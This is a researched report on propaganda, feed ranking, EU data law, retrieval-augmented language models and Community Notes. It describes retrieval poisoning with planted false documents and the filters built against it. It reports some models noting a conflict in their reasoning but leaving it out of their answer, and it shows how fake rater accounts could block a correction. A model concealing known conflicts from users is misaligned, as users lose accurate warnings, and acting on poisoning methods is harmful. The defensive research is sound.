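A feed can also penalise hostile posts, which requires no knowledge of the reader. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested this on 1,256 American users of X. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds without X's involvement. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as contempt for the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers treated a post as harmful if it had at least four. About a tenth of the posts in participants' normal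 feeds met this standard.

For one group, the extension moved these posts far down the feed, which cut the number people saw by 91%. After a week, this group felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than a control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. For another group, the extension added about 11 such posts a day, and this group felt 2.5 degrees colder than its own control group did. Both estimates are imprecise, with plausible ranges from almost no effect to more than 4 degrees.

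The extension moved down posts from either side, but it added only posts that matched the participant's own politics. Content that people agreed with therefore made them more hostile, and a recipient-conflict penalty would have let all of it through. This is more direct evidence of that weakness than the Russian campaign, because the researchers controlled who saw the posts. But they measured feelings, not opinions, so the experiment doesn't show whether hiding the posts would stop anyone from adopting a propagandist's beliefs.

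### Longer experiments and lasting effects

Stray and colleagues used a similar extension to test five ranking rules on Facebook, Reddit and X. The 9,386 participants used it during a six-month period around the 2024 US election. Two rules were nearly the opposite of a recipient-conflict penalty. One replaced political posts with posts that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans, such as a conservative figure taking a typically liberal position. The other added news from 95 credible outlets of varied political leanings. The remaining three promoted constructive posts or ones likely to appeal to both parties.

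Across all five rules, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other fell by 1.5 degrees. The added news had one of the clearest effects. It reduced the researchers' index of hostility by 0.044 standard deviations but didn't make people measurably better informed.

People in the stereotype and news groups also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.06 to 0.07 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news and content that contradicts people's preconceptions can be unpleasant, though both rules also added posts from accounts people hadn't chosen to follow. If disagreement is part of the reason, a recipient-conflict penalty would make feeds a little more pleasant, and a company might adopt it because users like it while describing it as protection.

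*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that ranking can change opinions as well as feelings. In 2023 the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm made opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. The share with a negative view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, rose from 33% to 41%. Hostility between the parties didn't change.

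Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The algorithm had promoted conservative content, which led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. This is another reason for caution about the Facebook result, because removing content that people have seen for years may do little even if it influenced them at first. A penalty introduced after a successful campaign could also come too late, because the campaign would already have changed people's beliefs and the accounts they follow.

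Some of the change may have come from people moving further in a direction they already favoured. Gauthier and colleagues say the effect on opinions about the criminal investigations into Donald Trump seems to have been concentrated among his more loyal supporters. A recipient-conflict penalty wouldn't have hidden pro-Trump posts from them.

### What the platform would have to know

To apply a recipient-conflict penalty, a platform must estimate what each user believes and what position each post takes, and set a weight for how far disagreement lowers a post in the feed.

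In 2020, Facebook's software already gave each user a score from 0 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning). Nyhan and colleagues counted everyone above 0.5 as conservative, and scored Pages and groups by averaging the scores of the people who followed them or shared their content. But a political leaning is a poor substitute for a belief on a particular subject. Someone who thinks burglary is rising might vote for either party, so the platform couldn't infer a user's view on burglary from a score of 0.3 or 0.7.

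A platform can also learn users' politics without trying to. In *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?*, Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2026) trained a simple recommendation system on the links that nearly 40,000 French Twitter users had shared. The system represented each user and each website with 12 numbers, which were adjusted during training to predict which sites each user would share. Although the system was given no political information, one of the 12 numbers came to track how far left a user was, and another how far right. Age and gender had much weaker relationships with the numbers.

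The researchers also describe how to shrink the two political numbers so that they affect recommendations less. Enlarging them would push each user's recommendations towards their own side, acting as a crude recipient-conflict penalty. These users' politics may have been unusually easy to infer because all of them followed politicians, whereas someone who mostly shares recipes would reveal much less.

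Estimating a post's position is harder than estimating its source's. Nyhan and colleagues judged sources because measuring the slant of so many kinds of content was too difficult. Language models have made such measurement more practical, and the one in the X experiment identified hostility about as consistently as trained people do. Identifying stance is a different problem, because a user may quote a false claim to mock it, and "burglary is up again, apparently" could be a complaint or a joke.

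### A ranking example

Suppose the platform ranks posts by this formula:

score = predicted interest − 0.5 × distance between the post and the reader's estimated belief

The woman's real position is 7 on the burglary scale. The table shows three posts from her feed, first with a correct estimate of her belief and then with an estimate of 3, which the platform might make if most of her friends think burglary is falling.

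| Post | Predicted interest | Score if the platform puts her at 7 | Score if the platform puts her at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: burglaries fell by a fifth (2) | 7 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| False: burglaries doubled (8) | 6 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| A neighbour's lost cat (no position) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Without a penalty, the true post would come first. With a correct estimate of her belief, the penalty puts the false post first and the true one last, below the cat post. The wrong estimate gives her a better feed, but the same kind of mistake would harm a reader whose belief is accurate.

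Across many users, even fairly accurate software would make a lot of mistakes. Suppose the platform classifies users by whether they think burglary is rising or falling, and gets 85% of them right. It also classifies posts by their position, and gets 90% of those right. Whenever a post seems to conflict with a user's belief, the platform moves it too far down the feed for that user to see. These accuracy rates are assumptions, since the published accounts don't give figures for this task.

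Each reader starts with 100 posts about burglary, of which 75 agree with her and 25 don't. This is roughly the ratio of like-minded to cross-cutting content in a typical Facebook feed. Ten of the 100 are propaganda. The last two columns show how many of those ten she still sees when the campaign mainly targets people who agree with it and when it mainly targets people who disagree.

| Reader | Agreeing posts seen | Conflicting posts seen | Propaganda seen, if 9 in 10 agree with her | Propaganda seen, if 9 in 10 conflict |
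|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 75 | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| Platform is right about her (85% of readers) | 67.5 | 2.5 | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| Platform is wrong about her (15% of readers) | 7.5 | 22.5 | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| Average | 58.5 | 5.5 | 7.2 | 2.8 |

On average the platform hides 36 posts per reader, and 16.5 of them, nearly half, agree with her. The share is this high because agreeing posts are three times as common as disagreeing ones, so even a small error rate hides many of them. The mistakes are also spread very unevenly across readers, and about one in seven loses nearly every post she agrees with and would probably notice that something was wrong.

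Better software would solve this problem, but a more serious one would remain. If the platform made no errors and the campaign targeted people who agreed with it, the penalty would hide all 25 conflicting posts, including only one of the ten pieces of propaganda. Propaganda would then rise from 10% to 12% of what she reads on the subject (9 of the 75 remaining posts). If the campaign targeted opponents, the same software would leave only one piece of propaganda in 75 posts. The platform would need to know which kind of campaign it faced, and if it could identify the campaign's posts that well, it could remove them instead.

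The platform could reduce its errors by leaving a reader's feed unchanged when it was unsure of her beliefs. It would then protect fewer people and miss many who hadn't made up their minds.

### What European law allows

In the European Union, a platform would need a legal basis for estimating its users' political opinions. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars companies from processing data that reveal political opinions unless an exception applies, such as the user's explicit consent or a substantial public interest set out in law. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that Article 9 can cover information that only indirectly reveals a sensitive characteristic. An estimate that someone leans right is therefore probably covered, even if she has never said so.

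The Digital Services Act (DSA) adds separate rules for advertising and for ranking ordinary posts. The table is based on the text from the Council of the European Union (2022) and, for Article 38, on a summary by the law firm Reed Smith.

| Rule | Advertising | Ranking of ordinary posts |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 9 | Applies | Applies |
| DSA, Article 26(3) | Bans adverts based on profiling that uses political opinions or other sensitive data | Doesn't apply |
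| DSA, Article 27 | Doesn't apply | Platforms must explain in plain language the main criteria that decide what users see, and any options for changing them |
| DSA, Article 38 | Doesn't apply | Very large platforms must offer at least one option that doesn't use profiling |

The difference between the two columns matters most when a user consents. Reed Smith notes that the advertising ban applies even with consent. A platform can't use a user's estimated politics to choose their adverts, but with their explicit consent it could use the same estimate to decide which of their friends' posts they see.

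Under Article 27, a platform that used a strong recipient-conflict penalty would have to tell users that it ranks posts lower for contradicting their opinions. Some users would probably object, and propagandists could read the explanation too. Article 38 would let users of the largest platforms avoid the penalty by choosing a feed that doesn't profile them, because such a feed can't compare posts with their beliefs. The EU Commission designates these platforms using a threshold based on 10% of the EU's population (Peers, 2026). Smaller platforms wouldn't have to offer a feed without profiling.

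Every use of personal data under the DSA still needs a valid basis under the GDPR, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's (2025) summary of draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. This would apply even to a platform that might argue it needs the estimates to fight propaganda and so meet its DSA duties. The final guidelines were still pending in November 2025, so details may have changed since.

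The EDPB's draft (2025) also discusses fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. Companies can't base these on sensitive data without explicit consent or a substantial public interest. The draft's criteria for significance include long-lasting effects and effects on people's behaviour or choices. One post's place in a feed hardly seems significant enough, but a penalty that protected people from propaganda would be meant to have both kinds of effect, and the case for applying this stricter rule would grow as the penalty became more effective.

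Faverjon and colleagues point out that existing legal rules may not properly cover a recommendation system that learns users' political positions without being designed to. A company that openly estimated beliefs to protect its users could face stricter treatment than one whose software used the same information without labelling it.

### How a manipulator could use the estimates

A database of what each user believes would also be useful to a propagandist, who could use it to choose the first message of a gradual campaign for each person or to find supporters to mobilise. Personal details added little to the chatbots' persuasiveness in a single conversation, so the estimates would probably be more useful for choosing whom to contact and when to move on to the next message.

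A propagandist could get the estimates by hacking the platform, bribing an employee or buying data that came from it. EDRi (2025), a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the EDPB's insistence that companies collect as little data as possible and don't pass on extra personal data to data brokers or advertising platforms. A recipient-conflict penalty works against the first aim because it needs a record of people's opinions on every subject a campaign might choose. The company's owners, or a government with power over it, could also use the estimates without any breach, and could change the penalty to hide criticism of themselves.

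The penalty could even reveal beliefs to someone who never saw the database. If a post reaches fewer people when they disagree with it, a campaign can publish two opposite messages from similar accounts and compare the number of views. The difference would roughly measure what that audience believes, and the campaign could repeat the test each week to see whether its propaganda was working.

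## Language models that check new text against what they know

The recipient of a message can also be a language model. To answer a user's question, an assistant often searches the web and bases its answer partly on the pages it finds. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Propagandists can use it to reach users indirectly, because an assistant that treats a false page as true may repeat its claims.

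A language model's equivalent of prior beliefs is what it learned in training, and a page that contradicts this creates a knowledge conflict. In May 2024 a search engine advised people to put glue in pizza sauce and eat one rock a day. According to *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026), its language model had relied on a forum joke and a satirical article, even though they contradicted what it had learned in training. A recipient-conflict penalty might have prevented both answers. Engineers can build such a penalty into an assistant, adjust its strength and test it on true and false pages about the same question, which is much harder to do with people.

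### Distance and confidence in older models

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six language models 1,294 questions, with and without a document containing the answer. They also altered the documents by varying amounts, for example by multiplying a drug dose by factors from 0.1 to 10.

One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, for agitation. The correct answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o said 20 mg when it had no document to consult.

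| Dose in the document | GPT-4o's answer after reading it |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (true) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

GPT-4o accepted the correction and rejected the most extreme doses, but it also accepted a dose 50% too high. In general, models were less likely to adopt a document's answer the further it was from their own. They also adopted it less often when they were more confident, as measured by the probability they gave their original answer. Depending on the subject, a 10-point rise in that probability reduced adoption by 1 to 4.5 points.

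The models were therefore already penalising content that conflicted with their own answers, but only weakly. When their own answers were right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o still followed the document 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31% of the time.

Wu and colleagues tried to strengthen the penalty by having a model answer with and without the document. They compared its confidence in each answer with its usual confidence in that situation, then kept the answer with the higher relative confidence. The table shows the effect, calculated from the published rates, on cases in which either the model or the document was right.

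| | Followed a false document, before → after | Kept a wrong answer despite a true document, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% → 21% | 4% → 17% |
| Llama-3 | 53% → 22% | 4% → 38% |

This is an improvement only if enough of the documents are false. On these figures, GPT-4o would make fewer mistakes overall if more than about a quarter of such conflicts involved a false document. For Llama-3, which had less knowledge to begin with, the share would have to be more than half.

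### Newer models and plausible falsehoods

Some newer models resist false documents much better than others. In *RAGStress*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) gave five models 700 exam questions with four answer options each. The false documents were fluent reference articles with a wrong answer in place of the right one.

| Model | Correct with no documents | Correct with true documents | Correct with false documents |
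|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 99.7% | 74.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 99.4% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 99.9% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 100% | 29.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 98.6% | 27.2% |

Every model did worse with false documents than with none. Knowing more did not guarantee that a model would resist them, since Qwen3-32B beat Opus 4.6 without documents but did little better than guessing with false ones.

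In *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), Luo, Rath and colleagues tested even newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. They chose 86 questions on health, economics and psychology that every model could reliably answer, then generated documents that argued for a wrong answer. In multiple-choice tests, the models usually adopted the document's answer, and only about a third of responses mentioned any conflict.

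The researchers also gave the models practical tasks based on the false documents, such as drafting a leaflet. The models pointed out the conflict almost every time when the false claim was very implausible, but only about a quarter of the time when it was highly plausible, which is when a user is least likely to catch the error. Gemini 3.5 Flash and two openly available models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the answer, so the user got no warning.

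Differences in how plausible the test documents were may also explain why earlier studies seemed to contradict each other. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares a study in which models kept their own answer 47% of the time with one in which they followed the document 96% of the time. The first study swapped names in existing text, while the second used fluent, well-supported falsehoods. A defence tested only on crude falsehoods will therefore seem more effective than it is.

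### Filtering the documents

Engineers can add a separate filter instead of relying on the model's own resistance. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, designed one that works in two stages:

1. The software sorts the retrieved documents into two groups by similarity of meaning. It removes a group whose members are suspiciously alike, since an attacker who mass-produces false pages tends to make them similar. A check on shared wording helps it avoid throwing out honest documents along with a single false one.
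2. The model writes down what it already knows about the question and compares this with the remaining documents. It discards conflicting or irrelevant material, then answers from whichever source it considers more reliable, its own knowledge or the documents.

The second stage combines a recipient-conflict penalty with a check on whether the documents agree with each other. The table shows the share of general-knowledge questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly with TrustRAG and two earlier defences.

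| Defence | No planted documents | 20% planted | 100% planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 26% | 2% |
| RobustRAG | 61% | 51% | 11% |
| Astute RAG | 75% | 77% | 61% |
| TrustRAG | 82% | 82% | 83% |

RobustRAG has the model answer from each document separately and then combines the answers. This limits the effect of a single false document but fails when most of the documents are false. Astute RAG and TrustRAG do better in that case because they also use the model's own knowledge.

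TrustRAG's 83% accuracy when every document was false shows how much it relied on the model's own knowledge. The model could answer 70% of these questions without documents, so the test is weak evidence of how well TrustRAG works on questions the model can't answer from memory. *CamoDocs* (2026) reports results on NeoQA, a set of questions about fictional events that no model could have learned about in training. Even without an attack, the filter that had protected the model from false information removed 91% of the retrieved documents, and with them nearly all the new information the model needed. Accuracy fell from 29% to 6%.

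Some tests can also make defences look worse than they are, because they count an attack as successful whenever the false answer appears in the model's reply, even if the model mentions it only to reject it. In one comparison from *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026), this method counted 60 successful attacks with TrustRAG and 60 without it. When a language model judged whether each reply endorsed the falsehood, the counts were 11 with TrustRAG and 35 without it.

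Later filters rely more on comparing documents. In *MIRAGE*, Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026) break documents into claims and keep those that several documents support. If too few claims remain, the model ignores the documents and answers from memory. *ShieldRAG* (2026) describes a system that collects the possible answers and searches for more evidence on each. These methods come closer to penalising falsehood, and a well-supported new fact is more likely to get through. But an attacker who can publish enough varied pages could supply the supporting evidence too.

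### Facts that change after training

A language model's training data ends at a date called its knowledge cut-off. Developers rarely make major updates between releases (*LLMLagBench*, 2025), so a model's knowledge becomes more out of date while it is in use. In the ClashEval tests, GPT-4o answered 9% of questions about recent news correctly without a document and 97% when given the right one.

Suppose an assistant's training data ends in a year when burglary was rising, and burglary then falls by a fifth. A filter based on the assistant's knowledge would rate the new police figures below the campaign's claim that burglaries doubled. The assistant would be in the same position as the woman who thinks burglary is rising, even though its belief was accurate when it formed.

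Models may be especially resistant to new text about facts that change over time or are disputed. Research summarised in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) found that documents were least persuasive on such facts. A model can also give an outdated answer even when its training included the newer fact. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found this in about 4% to 10% of the cases it examined across four fairly small models. The models could give the newer answer in these cases when the question included a cue about time.

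An engineer can partly allow for this by weakening the penalty on questions about events after the model's training cut-off. But the system must first recognise those questions, which is hard when they contain no date, as in "Is burglary rising?"

### Why no fixed penalty works everywhere

Pham Van and Tran argue that the best balance between a model's knowledge and its documents depends on how often the documents are right. They give a system 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. If a share π (pi) of the documents is right, any fixed rule has an average score of:

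average score = π × score on right documents + (1 − π) × score on wrong documents

In their tests, methods that followed the documents scored roughly 68 points per 100 questions when the documents were right and −65 when they were wrong. Astute RAG, which gives more weight to the model's own knowledge, scored 40 and −8. The formula gives these averages:

| Share of documents that are right | Following the documents | Astute RAG |
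|---|---|---|
| 25% | −32 | 4 |
| 50% | 2 | 16 |
| 90% | 55 | 35 |

Following the documents becomes the better policy once about two-thirds of them are right. A hospital assistant that reads only the hospital's own guidelines should therefore have a much weaker penalty than one that reads the open web.

The researchers also proved that the size of a disagreement alone can't show which side is wrong, because a document is as far from the model's answer as the answer is from the document. They checked this using AdaCAD, a method that measures how much a document changes the model's prediction of the next word. For false documents, the measure averaged 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it was wrong, which is practically no difference. A recipient-conflict penalty has the same problem when applied to people.

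A model can do better by using evidence about its own reliability. Pham Van and Tran built a system that asks the model six times what it knows, since a model tends to repeat what it knows and vary what it guesses. The operator also enters an estimate of π. When the estimate was accurate, the system beat the best fixed method by up to 26 points. But on questions about housing law, where the model was wrong 60% of the time, the system scored 2, while simply reading the document scored 11. An operator may struggle to keep the estimate accurate, because propagandists can lower π by publishing more false pages.

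### Training models to resist and accept persuasion

Developers can also train a model to respond differently to disagreement. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two small language models debate trivia questions. At each turn, the models produced several replies, and the researchers scored each reply by how many correct answers it contained or led to. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies.

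One version learned only from cases where it should have resisted persuasion, another only from cases where it should have accepted it, and a third from an equal mixture. The results for Llama 3.1 70B were:

| Training | Adopted misinformation | Kept a correct answer when challenged | Accepted a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 55% | 62% |
| Accept only | 86% | 42% | 66% |
| Resist only | 15% | 51% | 14% |
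| Balanced | 23% | 80% | 69% |

The resist-only model would be the best choice if misinformation were the only concern, but it also rejected almost every correction. Its training included no examples in which changing its answer was the right thing to do. Its average accuracy on a separate trivia test, measured before anyone challenged its answers, fell from 73% to 44%, partly because in some training runs it refused to answer questions at all. It was also no better than the original model at keeping correct answers, although resist-only training did help two smaller models with this.

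When the resist-only model worked with a weaker model, it kept disagreeing, and its partner also did worse than it would have alone. Balanced training made the 70B model a better partner, and its team's accuracy depended much less on which model went first.

The balanced model still seems to check plausibility. In a smaller model with the same training, the researchers could predict with about 96% accuracy whether the model would change its answer, using only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. Checking plausibility worked because the answers the model considered more probable tended to be correct. On a subject where its knowledge was badly wrong, the same check would lead it to reject corrections.

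### AI agents that trust those who agree

The training experiments involved at most two models at a time. In larger groups, AI agents may also have to decide which other agents to trust. In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 agents that discussed yes-or-no questions in pairs. Each agent kept a separate estimate of how much it trusted every other agent.

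The agents use belief-based trust updating, so an agent trusts a speaker more when the two agree. The speaker also influences the agent's opinion, but if the agent distrusts the speaker, its opinion moves away from the speaker's. If a trusted speaker says something surprising, the agent mostly revises whichever it is less sure of, its opinion or its trust. This is like choosing whether to doubt Lucy or your own estimate of Gil's age.

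The rule works very well when one agent is learning from one unreliable teacher. But when all 100 agents used it, they usually split into two camps that trusted their own members and distrusted the other side. The agents started with random opinions, so chance determined who joined which camp. No propagandist was involved, and the questions had no correct answers to settle the dispute.

The researchers then gave agents meaningless labels, A or B, and made some of them treat messages from their own group as more agreeable than they were. When this bias was common enough, trust split along the labels. In some cases opinions split too, while in others agents distrusted the other group even though the two groups held similar views on average. A propagandist might therefore divide agents by making a label matter to them, without changing their opinions on any issue.

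The simulated agents were simple learning programs, not full language models, but Caticha and colleagues also tested whether a language model updates its views in a similar way. The model's opinions moved in the direction the rule predicted in 95% of 550 measurements, and its trust did in 86% of 712. These tests covered only single updates, so it is still unknown whether a population of language models would polarise.

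### What applies to people

Language models share some of people's weaknesses, such as accepting plausible falsehoods and rejecting surprising truths. The split into camps resembles the one among the simulated scientists. Training models only to resist persuasion failed, which supports Mercier's worry about people who reject accurate information and suggests that media literacy courses should be tested on true claims as well as false ones.

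The methods for fixing these weaknesses are harder to apply to people. Researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times, with a true document, a false one or none, without it remembering earlier attempts. They can also discard a version that has become too resistant to new information. People remember previous questions, and nobody can restore their earlier beliefs after an experiment goes wrong. Even with models, correct answers can be misleading. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) points out that a model that ignores all its documents can give the same answer as a model that recognises a false document.

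Balanced training also requires knowing which answers are correct. The researchers could tell when a model should have changed its mind because trivia questions have known answers. The question of how many burglaries happen in a city also has a correct answer, at least in principle, but whether the city should spend more on police or on youth clubs depends partly on what people value. To train an assistant to resist persuasion about that spending, a developer would have to decide which changes of mind count as mistakes, and the assistant could then spread the developer's politics to everyone who used it.

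## Community Notes and penalties that do not depend on one reader's beliefs

A platform that penalises falsehood, like a developer who trains an assistant to resist persuasion, needs someone to decide which claims are wrong. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, leaves this decision to users who normally disagree. Platforms can also penalise senders for their behaviour, such as secretly running hundreds of accounts, regardless of what their posts claim. Neither approach compares a post with its reader's beliefs, so a post about burglary would be treated the same whether its reader thinks burglary is rising or falling.

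### How X decides which notes to show

A Community Note is a short correction or piece of context that appears under a post, which itself stays up. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the system, which they run for X. It works roughly as follows:

1. Users request a note on a post they think is misleading, or a contributor finds the post independently.
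2. A human contributor or an AI program proposes a note.
3. Other contributors rate the note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0).
4. An algorithm estimates whether people with different viewpoints approve of the note. If they do, X shows it to everyone. If they agree that it is unhelpful, X rejects it. Otherwise, the note waits for more ratings.

In practice, a note needs about ten ratings before X will show it. Researchers call this approach bridging-based ranking, because it promotes content that appeals to people who usually disagree. The algorithm predicts each rating with this formula:

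predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

Here μ (mu) is raters' overall tendency to find notes helpful, and i_u is how generous a particular rater is. The viewpoint factors, f_u for the rater and f_n for the note, are positions on a line with zero in the middle. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side of zero, and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept, i_n, measures how helpful people find the note after the algorithm has allowed for the other terms.

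The algorithm learns all these numbers from the ratings alone; X doesn't ask raters about their politics. People who rate the same notes in the same way get similar factors. If only one side likes a note, the product of the factors can explain the approval, so the intercept stays low. A high intercept means both sides approve. According to Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, X's basic rule is to show a note if its intercept is above 0.4 and its viewpoint factor is between −0.5 and 0.5. X has since added further models and filters.

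### Two notes on the same post

Suppose a campaign posts a made-up claim that burglaries doubled, and contributors propose two notes. One accuses the campaign of scaring voters. The other says that burglaries fell by a fifth and links to the police records. Suppose also, for simplicity, that all left-leaning raters have a factor of 1, all right-leaning raters have a factor of −1, everyone is equally generous, and μ is 0.3.

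| | Note attacking the campaign | Note citing police records |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters | 80, average rating 1.0 | 10, average rating 0.8 |
| Right-leaning raters | 20, average rating 0 | 10, average rating 0.7 |
| Average of all ratings | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Note's viewpoint factor | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Note intercept | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Does X show it? | No | Yes |

The attack has the higher average rating, but X shows the police note. The formula produces a 1 for the attack on the left and a 0 on the right with an intercept of 0.2 (0.3 + 0.2 ± 0.5). Another thousand approving raters on the left wouldn't raise the intercept. The real algorithm also pulls its estimates towards zero when a note has few ratings, but this would barely change these figures.

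The woman who thinks burglary is rising would therefore see the police figure under the false post, whereas a recipient-conflict penalty would have made her less likely to see it. But raters have prior beliefs too. If most right-leaning raters shared her view and gave the police note an average rating of 0.4, its intercept would fall to 0.3 and nobody would see the note. Bridging can thus act like a recipient-conflict penalty on corrections, with one side's beliefs determining what everyone sees. If both sides shared a false belief, they could approve a note that was wrong.

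### Corrections that never appear

Most notes never reach readers. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) analysed 213 million ratings of 2.3 million notes and found that X had shown 10.85% of them. The share was much lower on divisive subjects:

| Topic | Share of notes that X showed |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| COVID and vaccines | 9.0% |
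| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

Some of the unpublished notes deserved to fail, but raters also hold back good ones. DiResta's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) describes a false claim that officials were rigging the count against Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. The state's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials all disputed it. People and AI programs both proposed notes, but none got enough agreement to appear. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that before the November 2026 US midterm elections, Community Notes failed to flag the vast majority of the false election claims examined in a study by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources.

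Andreou and Sirivianos found a second division among raters, largely separate from left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided the political left and right, X showed 71.5% of those that also caused little division over institutions, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. This matters for propaganda about vaccines or the war in Ukraine, where people often argue about whether to believe official sources at all. X's formula has only one viewpoint factor, so it can't represent the second division separately. Adding another factor wouldn't by itself lead X to publish the notes that divide raters over institutions, because their intercepts were low with or without it. Requiring agreement across both divisions would make the rule stricter.

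### AI writers and other platforms

X has let AI programs propose notes since September 2025, but people still rate them. In the first seven months, X showed 18.0% of AI-written notes and 8.9% of human-written ones, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026). Miller and colleagues report that AI writers have helped raise the number of notes shown each day by 86%. For 42% of the posts with a published note in June 2026, only AI programs had proposed notes.

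Most of these AI notes come from X itself. *Briefing* (DiResta, 2026), a newsletter item written with journalists at Indicator, reports that six accounts run by X wrote 55% of all published notes in September 2026. The system was meant to take decisions about misinformation away from the company, but X now has considerable influence over which corrections users can consider, though not over how they rate them.

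The rules also reward AI writers for being agreeable. A program can submit 50 notes a day if its approvals exceed its rejections by 10% of its recent notes, and 500 a day if the margin is 20%. Before submitting a draft, X's program predicts whether raters will approve it. This saves volunteers' time, but it may discourage programs from correcting claims that one side strongly believes. Newspapers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model had a similar reason to avoid contradicting their readers.

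Other platforms have adopted the idea. Meta uses Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and has ended its professional fact-checking programme in the United States. TikTok has a version called Footnotes, and YouTube has introduced a similar feature. Coverage on Meta's platforms seems low, since Mantzarlis (2026) found in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* that notes on Instagram covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. He also reviewed Meta's notes on the midterms in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (2026), and found that some added something other than a fact-check. Meta and TikTok don't publish their data, a complaint made in *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), so outsiders can't examine their systems as closely as X's.

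### Effects on sharing and belief

Notes seem to reduce sharing once they appear. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after X attached a note, and another that found a 62% average reduction in the spread of misleading posts. They also cite a check of notes about COVID vaccines that found 97% were entirely accurate. Truong and colleagues, however, say there is only weak agreement among researchers that notes reduce the spread of misinformation, especially in the early stages and for posts by influential users.

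Delay limits the benefit of Community Notes. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that contributors typically wrote a note 9.7 hours after the misleading post, while the first correcting comment typically appeared within six minutes. Raters then need time to assess the note. Up to January 2025, published notes took an average of 26 hours to appear, according to figures cited by Truong and colleagues. The process may have become faster since, because R Street found that both AI and human notes typically reached a verdict in about six hours. In July 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, announced that X would message users about updates to notes, which could reach some people who saw a post before its correction. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *X will DM users about Community Notes updates*, this appears to copy something X already did.

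Delay and low coverage together limit how many reposts Community Notes can prevent. Between 2021 and January 2025, 13.55% of posts with at least one proposed note received a published one. As a rough estimate, if all posts with proposed notes spread equally, and each published note appeared after half of its post's reposts had happened, a 46% reduction in later reposts would remove only about 3% of all reposts of these posts. The true figure could be higher, because notes may go disproportionately to posts that spread widely.

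We also can't infer what readers believe from fewer reposts. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a review of 30 studies, which found that fact-checks in general had a modest effect on political beliefs (0.29 standard deviations). They also cite evidence that warnings on some false headlines make headlines without warnings look more accurate, which is a concern because Community Notes leaves most posts without a note. Notes also don't seem to make corrected users post less misleading content afterwards. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared users whose posts received a published note with similar users whose proposed notes never appeared.

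### How coordinated raters can block a note

A propagandist can manipulate a note's ratings instead of arguing with it. In the burglary example, two fake right-leaning accounts that rated the police note 0 would reduce its intercept from 0.45 to 0.39, and X would hide it. Getting the note that attacks the campaign published would take 14 such accounts, all rating it 1. The police note's intercept is easier to change partly because the note has few ratings and is close to the threshold, but the same is true of many real notes. The propagandist would first need to give the accounts a right-leaning rating history, which AI could do cheaply.

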